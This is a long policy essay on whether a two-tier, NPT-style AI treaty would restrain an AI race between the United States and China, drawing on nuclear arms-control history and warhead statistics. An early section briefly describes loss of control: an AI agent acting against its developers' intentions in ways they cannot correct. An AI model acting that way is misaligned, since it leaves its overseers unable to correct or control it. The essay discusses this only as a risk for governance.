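# Arms racing between the permitted states under a two-tier AI treaty

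## What a two-tier AI treaty would bind and what it would leave free

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five states may keep nuclear weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire any. Some writers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), in which a few states would go on developing the most advanced systems and all others would accept a ban or have one imposed on them. In a two-tier treaty of this kind, the states that may continue are the permitted states, or top tier, and those under the ban are the excluded states. For AI, the permitted states would include at least the United States and China.

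A two-tier AI treaty might let the United States and China build AI systems that it forbids every other state to build. If it placed few limits on those two, American and Chinese developers could race each other as hard as before, even if every excluded state complied fully. The treaty would still reduce the number of states racing. Whether it would do enough depends on where the danger comes from and on what the treaty requires of the United States and China.

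### The dangers at issue

The proposals cover different time horizons. The most distant concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. But most of the proposals would regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the computing power that developers need to train them.

One danger is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, recall that researchers at a small drug company set an AI program to search for toxic molecules and had some 40,000 candidates within a few hours. These included the nerve agent VX and many others that the program predicted would be far more toxic. The researchers meant no harm, but someone else might. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, worries most about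 engineered pathogens. Would-be attackers often lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions leave out, and a sufficiently good model could make up for this by troubleshooting their work as they went.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop, requires no ill will. O'Keefe gives the harmless example of a user who asks an AI agent to book a family holiday. The agent makes its own plan, then checks calendars, applies for visas, and reserves hotels. If a similar system were in charge of a large business or part of a government, people would need to be able to correct it reliably. O'Keefe points out that nobody has a strong guarantee that known methods would work on agents smarter than humans. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the important risks to fall on all of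 humanity, whichever states develop the AI, so an excluded state could suffer from an accident in a permitted one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add a class of structural risks, which come from changes in the incentives around a technology. Racing is one of them. A developer who would like six more months of testing may release a system now because a rival is about to release one, and the shorter testing makes an accident more likely even though neither side wants one.

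### How the NPT divides states

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and, according to the disarmament network PNND, entered into force on 5 March 1970. Its text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, is short and sets out the division of duties clearly.

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. It does not stop them from helping one another with manufacture, or limit how many weapons they make for themselves. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring such weapons, and from seeking help in making them. Under Article III these states also accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),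 which checks that they do not divert material from peaceful uses to weapons. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, but every party must attach safeguards to the nuclear material and equipment it exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. In return, Article IV preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties in a position to help others develop it to co-operate in doing so.

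Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so, and the fixed date means no other state can qualify. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its nuclear weapons.

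Only Article VI imposes an operative duty concerning the arsenals of the five, and it applies to all parties. Each must negotiate in good faith on measures towards "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a further treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no warhead limit and no deadline. On a plain reading, a government that negotiates sincerely but fails to reach agreement may keep building weapons. The preamble is slightly more urgent, declaring an intention to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date", but a preamble states purposes and sets no limits. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so any one of the five can block a ceiling on its own weapons.

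Spread means the technology reaching more states or groups, which nuclear writers call horizontal proliferation. Build-up means states that already have the technology acquiring more or better versions of it, which they call vertical proliferation. The NPT prohibits spread and backs the prohibition with inspectors. It addresses build-up with a promise to negotiate, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing after the treaty was signed in 1968.

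The same distinction applies to AI. Spread happens when a firm in an excluded state trains its first frontier model, and build-up happens when an American or Chinese firm replaces its best model with a stronger one. A nuclear power can build up by making a thousand more warheads of an old design, but AI developers can easily copy a finished model, so the AI build-up that matters is mostly in the quality of the systems and in the chips that train and run them. That makes it harder to measure than a build-up of missiles in silos.

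### What AI proposals copy from the treaty

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many adapt the idea of controlling a scarce physical input. That input is enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and the advanced chips that fill large data centres for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) confirms that "non-proliferation" in AI governance usually means limiting the spread of chips, for instance through export controls. The second paper also considers limiting the spread of algorithms and training data. There is a precedent in the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default.

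The nuclear treaty is an imperfect model for AI. Hatz lists the usual objections: AI is largely software, private firms lead its development, it changes fast, and governments share no view of its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Another difficulty is that Article IX relied on nuclear explosions, which are public events with dates, to divide states cleanly. AI has no equivalent event, so a two-tier AI treaty would have to name the permitted states, certify those that regulate well, or let control of the chip supply decide which states are permitted. Three proposals show what such a treaty would mean for the permitted states.

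Emery-Xu and colleagues stay closest to the original NPT. Their regime, which they call NPT+, combines non-proliferation rules that limit development to a few actors, agreements or norms that govern the technology among those few, and economic compensation for those who go without it. The compensation might include access to AI through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without holding a copy. The permitted states are a "club" of major powers in limited competition with each other. Other states may not acquire the technology, and the club enforces this with rewards, export controls and, where it can get them, treaty commitments. The researchers say NPT+ leaves "wide latitude for a few great powers" and so avoids the need for aggressive limits on the data centres and other infrastructure that the United States or China might want to build.

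Supporters of a two-tier treaty count the freedom it leaves the permitted states as a strength, because great powers may not join a treaty that asks much of them. Great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as those that smaller states accept from the IAEA, and they are more willing to support rules that preserve their advantage than rules that might leave them exposed if a rival cheated. Monitoring goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than monitoring work inside another country's laboratories. And cheating by a restricted state matters less than cheating by a great power, just as the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon alters the balance of power far less than the first did.

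This leaves only the second component to restrain the top tier, and Emery-Xu and colleagues define it loosely. It could include real limits. They cite the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap deployed warheads, as agreements that the NPT helped to support. But the definition of NPT+ does not require a treaty like START, and a club that agreed only on norms of use would satisfy it. Such norms govern what a state does with the systems it has, not how it trains the next one, and Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that many of the most severe dangers arise in development. They therefore conclude that non-proliferation could be enough if developers at some point no longer have a reason to take risks for more power. If the incentive to build a stronger system at some risk never falls, non-proliferation is "insufficient for safety and stability", although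 it might still help by reducing the number of actors who take that risk.

### Two proposals built on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. The scheme would grow in stages out of existing export controls. Members would first give each chip an identity and register it, then assign responsibility for it each time it changed hands and audit suppliers at random, then require security features in the hardware, and finally withhold chips from states outside the agency. Belfield thinks a small group of members could manage this, because many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries.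 Stockpiling would not help an excluded state for long, since each generation of chips soon falls behind the next.

The permitted tier is formally open, with no cut-off date, and a state could move up by adopting the rules and passing inspection. Members would also accept a limit that the NPT never placed on its five nuclear states: they could not use their chips for "excessively risky AI training runs" (a training run is the long computation that produces a model). The strictness of that limit would depend on what regulators count as excessive. The domestic rules Belfield builds on apply extra scrutiny to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, but this threshold triggers a review and is not a ceiling, and he expects it to rise as systems grow. A permitted state could therefore train a larger model every year and still comply, provided its regulator judged each one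 acceptably safe.

China is the harder problem for this design. Belfield expects an agency made up of American allies, without China, and he describes the agreement as continuing a situation in which chip restrictions keep China from competing at the cutting edge. The Secure Chips Agreement would therefore put China, the second party to the race, in the lower tier of a treaty it hasn't signed. The agreement would restrain the race through the allies' lead. Belfield reasons that if they are far enough ahead, especially with a joint project of their own, they can spend time on safety. The argument is sound if the lead is large and lasting, but Finke, writing two years later, works from a gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models. That gap leaves some room for caution but is hardly enough to make China irrelevant as a rival. Belfield leaves mutual limits between the two countries,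 "a new START for AI", to later work.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published on Lawfare in July 2024 and named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations, proposes a coalition with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Most states willing to accept the terms could join. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home under common safety standards, sharing the benefits widely, and preventing non-members from developing or possessing high-risk systems. To keep those systems from non-members, they would use export controls, strict security around trained models and perhaps restrictions built into the chips.

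This framework limits permitted states more explicitly than NPT+ does. A member must hold its own developers to the agreed standards, which might mean testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and restricting or withholding it if the tests went badly. International experts and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that failed could lose its membership and with it its access to chips. That threat would matter to most countries, but much less to the United States, whose firms and allies supply the chips, and O'Keefe counts on influential members such as the United States to correct the lapses of others. He also concedes that the framework suits a world in which private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them honestly, and that governments may be harder on companies than on their own military or intelligence projects. Safety standards also don't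 limit the pace of development, so two members that both met them could still compete to be first.

O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He thinks Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened without China if Chinese firms made their own advanced chips, because denying access to chips would no longer be effective. The United States can either keep China out and face a competitor bound by no shared rules, or let China in and depend on each government to police its own national champions. Restraint might instead come from outside the treaty, for instance if each side threatened to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects.

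### Agreements that bind the leaders

A universal halt has no top tier because it would stop the dangerous development everywhere, in the United States and China as much as in Brazil or Norway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts itself with the NPT on timing. The NPT contains a threat that already exists, while the draft is meant to prevent one from arising. Under a halt there would be no lawful build-up to race over, but each leading state would have to trust, or verify, that the other had stopped.

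Some agreements would restrict the leading states without halting their AI progress. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a compute cap, an upper limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Some states with much less capacity might remain outside the agreement, and the signatories would press them to join. Unlike the NPT, this agreement would first restrict the states with the most to give up. Finke cautions that developers would go on improving their training data and algorithms, so capabilities would keep rising even if the cap were below what companies commonly use today. In his pessimistic case, where neither side has the technical means to shut down the other's data centres, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

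## Arms racing among the five nuclear powers after 1968

The five nuclear-weapon states owned about 39,000 warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and about 70,000 in 1986. By that measure the treaty did not stop its permitted states from racing, but the measure is crude. The Soviet Union accounted for all of the net growth, and much of the competition was over what the weapons could do rather than how many there were. The agreements that eventually limited the two largest arsenals were separate from the NPT, so it is hard to say how much the NPT contributed to them.

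### Warhead numbers by state

CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reprints a yearly series compiled by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who have estimated the world's arsenals for decades. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) is the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) running tally of current arsenals. Its world total for the start of 2026 matches the one in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The same analysts produce both, so the match does not independently confirm the total.

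| State | 1968 | 1986 | Start of 2026, all warheads | Start of 2026, military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,224 | 24,401 | 5,042 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 9,399 | 45,000 | 5,420 | 4,400 |
| United Kingdom | 280 | 300 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 36 | 355 | 370 | 290 |
| China | 35 | 425 | 620 | 620 |
| All five | 38,974 | 70,481 | 11,677 | 9,235 |

The figures for 1968 and 1986 come from CNDP India and those for 2026 from Kristensen and colleagues. The last column leaves out intact retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, have about 510 more warheads, which brings the world total to 12,187.

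The American stockpile had peaked before the treaty existed. The US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the official count as 31,255 warheads in 1967, 29,561 in 1968 and 23,317 in 1986. From 1968 to 1986, the United States cut its stockpile by about a fifth, while the Soviet Union increased its own nearly fivefold and passed the American total in 1978. The United States had built early, and the Soviet Union caught up and kept building, so the two states were not matching each other warhead for warhead in these years.

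In the Norris and Kristensen series, the Soviet arsenal grew by fewer than 2,000 warheads a year in the early 1980s and then jumped by 5,800 in 1986. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* estimates that the Soviet Union had 4,277 retired but intact warheads that year, so the jump probably reflects a change in what the series counts. Without those warheads, the world total for 1986 would be about 66,200, and it would still be the peak year.

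Estimates of the smaller arsenals have also changed. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) used new information to raise the estimate of the British peak to about 500 warheads in the 1970s. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists 222 Chinese warheads for 1985, while the older series lists 425. These corrections hardly affect the world total, but the lower starting point makes China's recent growth look steeper.

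### More warheads on the same missiles

The United States kept competing as its stockpile shrank, replacing a few very large weapons with many smaller, more accurate ones. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US – USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, put the stockpile's total explosive power at 11,838 megatons in 1968 and 5,415 in 1986 (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The Titan II, deployed in 1963, carried a single nine-megaton warhead. The Minuteman III, which went on alert in August 1970, carried up to three 170-kiloton warheads, each less than a fiftieth as powerful as the Titan II's.

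The Minuteman III was a MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) missile, meaning it could send each of its warheads to a different target. After the main engines burned out, a small manoeuvring stage called the "bus" turned and slightly adjusted its speed before releasing each warhead. An ordinary missile carries only one warhead. Some earlier missiles carried several but scattered them around a single target, which was much less useful to the attacker.

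MIRVs let a state multiply its warheads without adding missiles. The United States reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles in April 1967 and still had 1,000 in July 1975, but by then 550 of them were Minuteman IIIs. This raised the number of warheads the force could carry from 1,000 to 2,100. The Soviet Union went further with larger missiles. In their later version, its 308 SS-18s could carry up to ten warheads each, or about 3,080 in all. Norris and Cochran counted 2,550 Soviet strategic warheads (those on intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and long-range bombers) at the end of 1972 and 10,212 at the end of 1986. They assumed that most missiles carried full loads but thought it unlikely that every one did, so the real figure was probably somewhat lower.

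The starting year of that comparison is awkward for arms control, because Washington and Moscow had signed their first agreement to limit such weapons in May 1972. The Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and set ceilings on launchers aboard submarines. It left out bombers and put no limit on warheads. Each side checked the other with "national technical means", mostly reconnaissance satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellite images could show silos and submarines under construction, but not how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone, so the two governments limited the launchers, which they could count.

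The United States and the Soviet Union had considered banning MIRVs. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that the Soviet Union was certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let its engineers catch up with American ones. Neither accepted the other's terms. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

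SALT I was due to last five years, but both sides kept observing it after it expired in October 1977. In 1979 they signed SALT II, which would have capped the number of MIRV missiles and the warheads on each type. The United States never ratified it. Both sides broadly kept to its limits for some years, but President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Finke warns of a similar problem with a compute cap for AI.

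### What the negotiators left out of Article VI

None of this broke the NPT. Article VI is loosely worded because the superpowers preferred it that way.

The negotiations took place in a committee of eighteen states in Geneva. In 1966 its eight non-aligned members asked for a treaty that came with, or led to, tangible steps to halt the arms race and reduce existing stocks. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union tabled in August 1967 had no operative article on disarmament, only hopes in the preamble. Mexico then proposed an article that obliged the nuclear states to negotiate an end to all nuclear tests and to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the elimination of existing stockpiles and the means of delivering them.

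Washington and Moscow accepted the duty to negotiate but dropped the list of specific disarmament measures, arguing that tying the treaty to them would delay or prevent it. They also extended the duty from the nuclear states to all parties, so it no longer singled out the nuclear states. Sweden secured two small improvements in early 1968, the words "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". India, which had wanted the existing powers to stop producing weapons when everyone else gave them up, refused to sign.

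A test ban and a halt in manufacture might have done most to slow the race, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty included neither. Without a test ban, the five powers could go on testing new designs, including the compact warheads that MIRV missiles need. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. That same year, the International Court of Justice gave Article VI a stronger reading, advising that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The opinion isn't binding and set no deadline.

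Two of the treaty's five top-tier states, France and the People's Republic of China, did not join until 1992. France had declined to take its seat at the negotiations in Geneva, and China had no part in them. Article VI did not apply to either state until it joined, though France said from the start that it would behave as if it were a party.

Membership made no consistent difference to how France and China behaved. France built its arsenal outside the treaty, going from 36 warheads in 1968 to some 540 in 1992, as Kristensen and Norris estimate, and cut it to about 300 within two decades of joining. China has built most of its arsenal as a member in good standing. Atomic Archive lists 234 Chinese warheads in 1995 and 350 in 2020, and the current estimate is 620.

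### Separate agreements between Washington and Moscow

Binding limits on the top tier came from agreements between two of the five powers, the United States and the Soviet Union. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on strategic weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the following month delayed the talks until late 1969. SALT I was one result of the talks.

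Its companion, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptor missiles at each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. They reasoned that if one state could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. Each side again checked compliance mainly by satellite, and a joint commission heard complaints. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. A day later Russia renounced START II, a signed agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

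The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept permanent posts outside one missile plant in each country, but each side could remove a missile's nuclear charge before destroying the rest. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles and had built many.

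START I, signed in July 1991, was the first agreement in force to limit strategic warheads directly. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, although not every warhead counted toward the limit. Because a missile's nose cone hid the number of warheads inside, the negotiators assigned an agreed number to each type of missile, and inspectors could open a sample of missiles to check that none carried more. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces and on missile test flights. START I took effect in December 1994 and expired on schedule in December 2009.

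Official figures show that reductions in the American stockpile did not closely follow these agreements. The stockpile fell from 23,575 warheads in 1987 to 11,511 in 1993, before START I had taken effect. Much of that fall came after Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced in late 1991, without a treaty, that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. From 1994 to 2001, while the two sides were making the reductions that START I required, the American stockpile fell by only about 4%. It then halved between 2002 and 2008. The one new agreement in that period, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, applied only to deployed strategic warheads and had no inspections of its own.

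Kristensen and Norris explain much of the mismatch by noting that arms control agreements did not require anyone to destroy warheads and did not cover short-range weapons or those in storage. A state could comply by moving a warhead from a missile into storage. Governments may also have begun cutting in anticipation of START I, which they had been negotiating for years, so counting only the cuts made after it took effect probably understates its influence. But treaty compliance cannot account for most of the American reduction, and Kristensen and colleagues object when officials credit recent agreements with a worldwide fall in warheads that happened mostly in the 1990s.

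New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year, and an inspector could ask to see how many warheads a particular missile carried. The two governments also exchanged figures twice a year. In September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. (The FAS estimate for Russia is now 1,796, largely because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.)

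Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing replaced it.

### The position in 2026

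The end of New START removed the legal limit on American and Russian strategic forces and, as Kristensen and Korda point out, the last source of treaty declarations about them. Neither country would need new missiles to expand its forces. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Russia could put more warheads on each modernised missile, while the United States could load more onto its existing launchers or reactivate empty ones. FAS estimates that Russia already has 810 strategic warheads in reserve and that the United States has about 1,930 reserve warheads of all kinds. These reserves are left over from MIRVs and from treaties that let each side keep the warheads it took off its missiles.

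Neither the United States nor Russia has clearly begun a large expansion. The American stockpile was roughly stable in 2025, and SIPRI's higher estimate for Russia reflects new information about existing forces as well as new deployments. Both states are replacing nearly every missile, submarine and bomber they have. No treaty now restrains these programmes, but industrial problems are slowing them. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. Russia's heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and more of its test flights have failed than succeeded.

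The number of warheads available to armed forces worldwide rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this was the ninth annual increase in a row. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads will soon be produced faster than old ones are dismantled. Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to about 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260.

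China's build-up is the largest change. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris estimated its arsenal at about 250 warheads. SIPRI put it at about 600 in January 2025 and 620 a year later. The US Defense Department has predicted about 1,000 by 2030, depending on how many silos China completes and how it loads its missiles. The department also says China has already put more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Kristensen and Korda judge that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads, so its rank under a treaty would depend on which of the two the treaty counted.

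China stores most of its warheads separately from their missiles. SIPRI thinks that up to 34 may be deployed, and it interprets those deployments and the early-warning system China is developing as an attempt to ensure that China could retaliate after an attack. Other states respond to the weapons whatever China's motive. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports SIPRI's observation that advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States cite the Chinese deployments to argue for an American response. The next ceiling on the American arsenal would thus have to take account of China as well as Russia, and no agreement has ever limited the size of China's arsenal.

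### Whether the NPT helped to bring about the later cuts

One could conclude from this history that the NPT was irrelevant to the build-up of arsenals. The treaty was in force throughout both the Soviet expansion of the 1970s and early 1980s and the reductions that followed, so it cannot by itself explain why the trend reversed. The end of the Cold War can explain the reversal, and the steepest American cuts came at that time. France and China also support this conclusion, since after joining the treaty France cut its arsenal and China expanded its own.

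Defenders of the treaty argue that it made agreements between the two largest nuclear powers possible by keeping the number of nuclear rivals small. Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on this argument when they credit the NPT with supporting the START agreements. On this view, the treaty was a necessary condition for the cuts but not their immediate cause, so the objection about timing does not apply.

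There is some evidence that additional rivals make it harder for two powers to limit their arms. In September 1967 the United States announced a missile defence system and justified it by the threat from China, which had about 25 warheads. The US government also faced domestic pressure to match Soviet defences, but China's very small arsenal, even if only a pretext, helped to launch a programme that the two superpowers then had to negotiate away. During SALT I, the Soviet Union claimed the right to extra submarines if Britain and France enlarged their fleets, and it pressed for years to have British and French missiles counted in the INF talks. If West Germany or Japan had also acquired nuclear weapons, both superpowers would have had more such claims to settle.

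The best single piece of evidence is START I. When the Soviet Union broke up, strategic weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia refused to bring START I into force until all three had joined the NPT as non-nuclear states, and START I took effect in December 1994, on the day Ukraine joined. Russia thus made a cap on the number of nuclear states an explicit condition for cuts by the largest two. It is less clear that the NPT was essential, because Russia would surely have demanded that Ukraine give up the weapons anyway, and the parties could have written the promise into another document. The NPT gave Ukraine a ready-made status to accept and provided inspectors to verify it.

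China's present build-up suggests a limit to this argument. The number of permitted states has not changed, but the United States and Russia now find it harder to negotiate a ceiling on their own arsenals because China's is growing. If third parties obstruct cuts, the size of their arsenals matters as well as their number, and the NPT controls only the number.

Records of how governments set their force levels could help to separate the two readings. If American and Soviet planners had contingency plans to add weapons for each new nuclear state, or rejected a proposed ceiling because they expected more such states, then the treaty's cap on the number of nuclear states helped to hold down their arsenals. If they sized their forces only against each other, the cap had no such effect. The Soviet demands over Britain and France suggest that the cap mattered, but Moscow eventually dropped its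 demand in the INF talks and signed the INF treaty, which suggests that it didn't.

Even complete records could not show what would have happened without the NPT. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the actual number stayed far below that. But alliance guarantees, cost and joint pressure from the superpowers also held states back. We therefore can't tell whether the NPT made the cuts possible or the superpowers would have cut just as much without it. Preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons was not enough to restrain the five permitted to have them, since their combined arsenals kept growing until 1986. If a two-tier AI treaty helped only by making later limits easier to agree, the United States and China would still face the dangers of whatever they built before those limits took effect.

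## Why the nuclear build-up levelled off, and whether an AI race would

American and Soviet leaders agreed to cut their strategic forces only after one more warhead had become worth very little to either side. Drawing on this precedent, Emery-Xu and colleagues judge whether non-proliferation would be enough for AI by whether the incentive to take risks falls as the technology improves.

The nuclear case meets this test less clearly than has been suggested, because both superpowers kept building weapons long after they could have stopped. An AI race may not meet it at all.

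### The value of one more warhead

A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can retaliate even after absorbing a surprise attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces the policy back to the 1940s and 1950s, when the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the result: whichever superpower attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.)

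A hypothetical example shows why building more warheads brings diminishing returns. Suppose that 200 surviving warheads are enough to deter any attacker, and that one warhead in ten survives a surprise attack. A state then needs 2,000 warheads. If it builds 2,000 more, 400 will survive instead of 200, but the enemy was already deterred. If the state instead moved its warheads to submarines and half of them survived, it would need only 400 in total.

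The number of warheads a state needs can also rise. If the rival's missiles become so accurate that only one warhead in twenty survives, the state needs 4,000 to be as safe as before. Additional warheads bring diminishing returns only while the surviving share holds steady, and that share depends on the rival's technology.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would pay. Let V be the value of disarming the rival, π the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. The attacker breaks even when

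V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D at 100 and I at 1, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth 102 to justify attacking, and one with a 10% chance needs a prize worth 910. More warheads protect the defender only by lowering the attacker's chance of success, π, or by raising D, and beyond some point they do little of either.

### Why the superpowers kept building

At the end of 1972 the Soviet Union had 2,550 strategic warheads. A tenth of them would have been 255, which was enough by the invented numbers above. The Soviet Union still quadrupled its warheads by 1986, and it did not sign START I with the United States until 1991, nineteen years after it had enough.

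Part of the explanation is that the weapons were never only for deterrence. Planners on both sides aimed many warheads at the other's missiles, bombers and bases, so the number they needed depended on how many targets the other side had. At two warheads per silo, an attacker needs 2,000 warheads for 1,000 silos, and two more for every silo the enemy adds. MIRVs made this kind of attack look practical. Fully loaded, the 308 Soviet SS-18s could in principle have covered all 1,000 Minuteman silos with about 1,000 warheads to spare. American submarines would still have survived to retaliate, but many in Washington treated the threat to the silos as a reason for new weapons.

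Planners also prepared for the worst. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead. *Are you really in a race?* includes this episode among its cautionary tales. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the American build-up was already under way. In 1967 Robert McNamara, then the US defense secretary, admitted that his country had more warheads than it needed. He said that in 1961 he had seen no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a large missile force, only that it could build one, and had thought it his duty to plan for the worst plausible case. He also conceded that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

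Domestic politics also pushed both sides to build more missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the US Air Force wanted several times as many Minuteman missiles as the 1,000 it eventually got. In the Soviet Union two design bureaux competed to build the next medium-sized intercontinental missile, and the leadership settled the quarrel by deploying both designs, the SS-17 and the SS-19.

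This record weakens the plateau argument without refuting it. Surplus warheads made START possible, since each side could give up thousands of them and still be able to retaliate. But diminishing returns were not enough to produce the limits, which also took two decades and a change of political climate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that, from a material standpoint, a nuclear race can stop once each side can destroy the other after being attacked, but it allows that a larger arsenal may still bring status.

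### The case for increasing returns in AI

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that replacing nuclear weapons with AI in this history could produce a similarly turbulent story. An AI race may well resemble the early part of that history. For it to level off as the nuclear build-up did, AI would need an equivalent of second-strike capability, a level beyond which more capability adds little.

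Stafford and Trager doubt that an AI race would level off. They point out that most models of arms races assume diminishing returns. If two navies have a hundred ships each, for example, one more changes the balance far less than it would if each had a single ship. The race to get the first nuclear weapon was different, because a state that had almost built a bomb had gained almost nothing until a final breakthrough changed its position at once.

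They think AI shares features of both the race for the first bomb and the later build-up of warheads, but is more like the first. Advances in AI now bring immediate benefits in areas from defence to marking homework. The returns may diminish, but more slowly than the returns to spare warheads, because new technology opens up new uses. There may also be tipping points further ahead. For example, an AI system able to improve itself might quickly gain abilities that would give whoever controlled it a huge advantage. They caution that nobody knows how much time or effort reaching such a point would take, and that self-improvement might have steeply diminishing returns, in which case these rapid gains would never come.

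Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two advantages the first superintelligence might bring. It might produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems, or raise economic growth so much that the balance of power shifts without such a weapon.

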